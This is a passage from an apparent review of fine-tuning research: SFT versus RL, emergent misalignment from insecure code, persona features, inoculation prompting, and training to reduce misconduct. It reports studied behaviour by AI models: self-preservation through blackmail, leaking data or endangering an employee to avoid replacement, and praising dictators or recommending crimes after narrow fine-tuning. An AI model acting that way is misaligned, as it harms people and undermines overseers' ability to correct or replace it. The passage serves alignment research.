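The average over the twelve other tests also needs some caution, because RL's gains on three of them account for almost eight of the ten points. On MMLU-Pro, one of the three, the base model scored 9.2 per cent and the RL model 45.7, while SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per question brought the score down to 1.1. Guessing would score about 10 per cent on this multiple-choice test, so the SFT model must often have failed to give an answer in a form that could be scored. Some of the apparent difference in general reasoning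 therefore probably comes from answer format.

### What the model loses

A model can learn a new task well and become worse at others. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that SFT caused more of this forgetting than RL. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, a model forgets more the further its output probabilities move, and RL tends to move them less because it trains on the model's own text.

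Suppose a model writes its correct answers in one style 99 per cent of the time and in another style 1 per cent of the time. RL that rewards only correctness rewards both styles equally, so it creates no pressure to change the proportions. SFT on demonstrations in the rarer style pushes the model to use that style every time, even though this does not make the answers more correct. The larger the change, the more it can disturb abilities unrelated to the demonstrations.

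de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested whether it matters who wrote the text. They wanted to give Qwen3.5-4B a particular attitude, either concern for animal welfare or a wish to keep itself running. In both cases they began with answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then had either GPT-4.1 or the Qwen model itself rewrite them to bring out the reasons for the attitude. They trained separate copies on the two sets and measured accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

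The copies trained on Qwen's own rewrites kept more of their accuracy. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, also lowered the scores, while rewrites by the larger Qwen3.6-27B did about as little harm as the student's own. So the damage seems to depend on how much the text differs from what the student would write, not on how capable the other model is. De la Fuente and Conmy call text by another model "off-model" rather than "off-policy", because the student's rewrites of another model's answers are also off-policy in the usual sense but did less harm.

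However, GPT-4.1's rewrites produced the intended attitude more strongly, so the student's rewrites may have done less damage partly because they taught the student less.

### Mixing in the model's own text

Developers often want to use one model's text to teach another model something it would not have written itself. de la Fuente and Conmy tried to prevent the damage in such a case with replay, which means adding some of the student's own text. They used an existing training set in which Claude Opus answers questions from the viewpoint of a philosophy of impermanence. The set was meant to make Qwen3-32B less likely to misbehave out of self-interest. Training on it reduced misconduct in simulated scenarios but also lowered the model's GPQA score.

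The replay data were Qwen3-32B's answers to ordinary instructions unrelated to the philosophy. The researchers added these answers at different times, and also tried replacing them with Claude Sonnet's answers to the same instructions.

| Added to the philosophy data | GPQA score | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Falls | Low |
| Qwen's own answers, mixed in from the start | Mostly recovers | Low |
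| Qwen's own answers, after the other training | Recovers | Rises again |
| Sonnet's answers, in place of Qwen's | Does not recover | Low |

The last row shows that practice on ordinary requests isn't enough, because Sonnet's answers to the same requests didn't help. Timing matters because, as the third row shows, later training on the model's own answers restored its old abilities but also some of its old behaviour.

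Similar methods make the demonstrations more like the student's own writing. Yu and colleagues describe approaches that keep the student's correct solutions and, where it fails, have it rewrite a reference solution in its own way. On-policy distillation goes further and trains only on text that the student has written. The success of DeepSeek-R1's students, which learned mathematics from another model's reasoning, need not conflict with all this, because a model can improve in the subject it practises while getting worse at others, and a test of that subject alone won't reveal the loss. Lin and colleagues, for example, trained Llama on Qwen's reasoning with excellent results in two games, but those results don't measure any change in its knowledge of science.

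The evidence for replay has a similar gap. de la Fuente and Conmy relied mainly on GPQA, and acknowledge that a model might reason as well as before on ordinary questions but worse on questions close to the new behaviour. They also mention that the model sometimes failed to produce an answer on GPQA, so some of the lost points may not reflect lost knowledge.

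## Insecure code and ethical advice: what a model infers from examples

The card game demonstrations fitted both the rule that a king is always worth 10 and the rule that it is worth whatever the prompt states. Any set of examples fits more than one rule, and the SFT loss can't favour one over another if they predict the examples equally well. Learning the wrong rule loses points in a card game, but when the examples show how an assistant behaves, it can change the assistant's behaviour on subjects the examples don't cover.

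### Code with hidden flaws

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 ordinary programming requests, each with an answer that contained insecure code. Some of this code would let an attacker send commands to a database, for example, or give too many people access to a file. The answers didn't mention the flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned models sometimes gave answers that praised dictators, recommended crimes or expressed a wish to destroy humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

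Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, summarise how often it happened:

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | About 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.7% |

In a repeat of the Qwen experiment, 6.6 per cent of the coherent answers were misaligned, which is close to the original figure given a sample of only 400 answers. The standard test has just eight questions, all open-ended enough to allow misaligned answers, so these rates don't show how often a model would give such answers in ordinary use.

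One control experiment shows that the flawed code alone doesn't cause the broad misalignment. Betley and colleagues kept the code but reworded the requests so that the user asked for insecure examples for a security course. The misalignment was largely absent from models trained on this version. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the two training sets have nearly identical tokens but imply different intent.

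### What the examples imply about their author

A simple calculation shows why the request might matter so much. Suppose that a model starts with three ideas of what the assistant might be like, and that each flawed answer makes some of them more plausible. After n examples, the share of belief in each character is proportional to

starting share × pⁿ,

where p is the chance that this character would write flawed code without being asked to. The numbers below are invented.

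| Character | p | Starting share | After 1 example | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 2% | 98% | 75% | 0.6% | Under 0.001% |
| Careless | 30% | 1.9% | 22% | 41% | 7% |
| Malicious | 90% | 0.1% | 3% | 58% | 93% |

If the user asks for flawed code to use in a course, all three characters would supply it, so these examples leave each character's share unchanged.

This is only an analogy, since SFT adjusts a network's weights in small steps and doesn't compute such shares. The calculation also leaves out a fourth character, who is careful and honest except when writing code. That character fits the examples as well as the malicious one does, and a model that learned it would behave normally on every other subject. The hard part is therefore explaining why models often learn the broader rule.

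Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the role of the prompt more directly. They trained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", then tested it without the prompt. The model still wrote insecure code, but it gave far fewer misaligned answers to other questions. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked. A similar prompt that mentioned only writing code did not, so the protection depends on the prompt's meaning.

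They suggest that the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, which leaves less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. On this view, the request for teaching material worked the same way. But the protection isn't complete, because some system prompts brought the misaligned answers back, even though the researchers had never used those prompts in training.

Another of their datasets contained only unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it also produced some misalignment. Tan and colleagues propose that the model treats even these answers as a sign of malice, and the prompt about an evil assistant did reduce the effect. Bad taste is at best weak evidence of bad intent, although a perverse character may be more likely to express such tastes than a pleasant one.

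### A bad character inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the effect isn't limited to code by fine-tuning the model on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset caused broad misalignment. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

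They then used a sparse autoencoder to break down the model's activations into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful training and strengthened or weakened them one at a time. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several other influential features relate to sarcasm and satire.

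The team argues that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including bad ones. Making a bad character more active lowers the loss on harmful demonstrations, but also brings out the character's other habits. The steering experiments are good evidence that these features can cause the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides similar evidence from the training itself. Blocking a small set of directions in the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero.

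Other researchers see the change as a loss. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment a model learned earlier. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that fine-tuning caused about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as in one that had. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning both shifts the assistant towards darker characters and makes the model worse at keeping its characters distinct.

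### Why the change is sometimes narrow

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful training had more effect on questions that were closer to the training data. A switch to one bad character should instead affect all questions in much the same way. The researchers took the model's internal representations of 822 test questions before harmful training, and measured how far each was from the average of the training prompts. After training, the rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before training.

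The reported correlation is for the layer of the network where it was strongest, and the answers were averaged in groups of up to 20 questions, so the relationship is probably looser for a single question. Still, it helps explain why insecure code tends to have a weaker effect than bad advice, since most test questions look more like requests for advice than for code. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice cut misalignment by about half on average.

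Li, Dai and colleagues also doubt that there is one common "misalignment direction" in the activations. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found in that model reduced misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found after training on insecure code increased them to 15.3 per cent. This is strong evidence against a single direction that works for every dataset, and hard to reconcile with the claim in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that four unrelated kinds of data share a common core.

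Their case against personas in general is weaker. When they told untrained models to act evil, distance no longer predicted harm on average, with a mean correlation of −0.08. But the correlations for the four models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so there were strong relationships in opposite directions. The two accounts are also compatible, because a fine-tuned model might take on a bad character more often when a question resembles its training data.

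The training method also affects how often the model gives misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code and got 3.4 per cent misaligned answers with low-rank adapters, but only 0.3 per cent when they trained all the parameters. They suggest that an adapter has little capacity, so it can lower the loss efficiently by strengthening a character the model already has, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the narrow habit of writing insecure code. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still gave more than 20 per cent, so capacity can't be the only factor. With that data, steering the model away from the bad character during training raised the rate from about 24 to about 50 per cent, so blocking a direction is not a reliable remedy.

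According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that the broad change is easier for a model to learn than the narrow one. This is the best available explanation of why a model doesn't simply become an honest assistant that writes bad code, but nobody can yet use it to predict reliably which change a new dataset will cause.

### Teaching a model to resist temptation

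If bad examples can teach a model bad character, good examples might teach it good character, unless they also fit some narrower rule. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, using three fictional situations in which a model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. In the blackmail test, the model handles a company's email and discovers that an employee is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs, averaged over the three tests.

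To reduce the misconduct, the team first had Claude invent many similar temptations, and kept about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Training on these reduced misconduct only to 15 per cent, although every example showed the right decision in a situation much like the test.

They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still made the correct decisions, but it now explained its ethical reasons more fully. These explanations were part of the visible answer because the team had turned off the model's separate reasoning. Training on the best version of this dataset reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent.

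An assistant that refuses without explanation may have principles, may have learned to avoid one kind of trap, or may have been busy with another task and ignored the opportunity. An answer that explains why sabotage is wrong fits the first explanation much better than the others. The team also tried putting a prompt that encouraged ruthlessness in front of good responses, and report that this reduced misconduct further. This is the reverse of inoculation, since good behaviour is stronger evidence of good character when the instructions encourage the opposite.

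### Advice in place of temptation

Training on situations so close to the test makes the test less informative, so the team also built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences do more without human approval. The assistant explains the trade-offs and says that the people responsible for the grid should decide.

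The team produced these conversations in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections.
2. For each section, have Claude generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's prompt.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt.
5. Generate a response with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the conversation and the relevant section, and have it rewrite the response to fit the constitution better.

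Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of temptations, which had brought misconduct down to about 1 per cent. To find out which steps mattered, the team left out one rewriting step at a time.

| Training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Advice, all six steps | About 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

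Nearly all of the benefit therefore depended on the final rewrite. But rewriting can change the advice, the tone and the level of detail as well as the reasons, so this comparison doesn't show that the reasons produced the benefit.

The advice dataset also produced the best results on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour, which covered many situations unlike those in training. The temptation data had reduced misconduct in the three tests but did not improve results on these held-out measures. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such temptations and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. A low misconduct score can therefore mean that training has reduced the tested behaviour without fixing the wider problem.

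Anthropic tested its own models, using its own tests and definition of good behaviour. However, the team chose models that had finished pretraining before it published the blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have learned about the test during pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other laboratories may get different results, and that a score of zero doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

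### The same examples, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) is a more controlled test of how explanations affect what a model learns. It shares several authors with the Claude study but uses open models. The method adds a stage between pretraining and SFT, in which the model trains on documents about its intended values.

In the clearest experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1-8B trained on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The reason given to one copy was that the preferred cheeses are affordable, and the reason given to the other was that they are American. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural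 questions. The conversations were the same, so the difference must come from the documents.

They then applied the method to self-preservation. The documents gave reasons why a model should accept being replaced, based partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations. In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent and could leak data or endanger an employee to avoid replacement.

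| Model | Misconduct before | After demonstrations with reasoning | After documents and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents also cut the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the kind of demonstration. This advantage may not last at larger scales. With up to 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B showed close to zero misconduct with or without the documents, so the test could no longer measure a difference between the methods.

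The team compared documents that stated five rules with documents that added either explanations or more detailed sub-rules. Both additions reduced misconduct, but explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which the model reinterpreted a safety rule to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with explanations, and to 12 per cent with sub-rules.

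### Putting the answer in a box

De la Fuente and Conmy tested the effect of stated reasons on a much simpler behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions that put the final answer in a box, then asked it for things like gift ideas, facts and technical instructions. The examples fit both "box every answer" and "box answers to mathematics problems". They wanted the model to learn the first rule, so they tried adding a sentence to the start of each training response.

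| Added sentence | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| A statement that the assistant always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| "This is one question from a larger set of problems." | 62.5% |

The first two rows look like a small-scale version of the Claude result. The model still boxed 97.4 per cent of answers outside mathematics even when the researchers left the boxed part of the answer out of the loss but kept the reason.

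The third row complicates this, because the sentence gives no reason and doesn't mention boxes. Other irrelevant sentences gave between 21.5 and 62.5 per cent, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation. The model may learn to open every response with the same sentence and then continue with the rest of the pattern it learned with it. If so, part of the benefit of a stated reason may come from its familiarity as an opening rather than its content. The gap between 62.5 and 94.5 per cent suggests that the content matters too.

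A sentence about boxes is also very different from ethical reasoning. The researchers' experiments with concern for animal welfare and self-preservation are more similar to it. Training on answers that explained the reasons for an attitude produced that attitude more strongly than training on answers that gave mostly practical reasons. This held for both self-preservation and concern about animals, so explaining reasons can strengthen unwanted attitudes as well as good ones.

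### How long the lesson lasts

Emergent misalignment can be easy to remove. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code after it had been trained on insecure code. After 35 small updates, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead brought the rate down to 0.5 per cent in the same number of updates. But by the end of the second round of fine-tuning, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

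Part of such a recovery may be an artefact of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. The model recovered within about 40 safe examples and resisted further attempts to misalign it. The researchers then found that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They studied only one model and did not check OpenAI's data, so their result calls for caution about the earlier finding but does not refute it.

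Good behaviour can wear off in the same way. De la Fuente and Conmy took two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li, Wichers and colleagues had released, one trained only on demonstrations and the other on documents first. They trained both further on the model's own answers to ordinary requests, which had nothing to do with ethics, and measured how much of the improvement was lost:

share lost = (misconduct now − misconduct after alignment training) / (misconduct of the original model − misconduct after alignment training).

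At its worst point, the model trained only on demonstrations had lost 88 per cent of its improvement, and the model trained on documents first had lost 39 per cent. If alignment training had reduced misconduct from 45 to 5 per cent, for example, misconduct would rise back to about 40 per cent in the first model and 21 per cent in the second. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the direction is more reliable than the exact size. Both models' science scores again recovered, so a developer who checked only for lost abilities would have missed the damage.

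The gains from Anthropic's training were more durable in one test. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, one with ordinary SFT and three that had first trained on documents about the constitution, and then gave all four RL. The three trained on documents started out better aligned and stayed ahead throughout. However, this RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the earlier training. RL that rewards only success at programming or other tasks would be a harder test. De la Fuente and Conmy did not try RL, which they name as an important next step.
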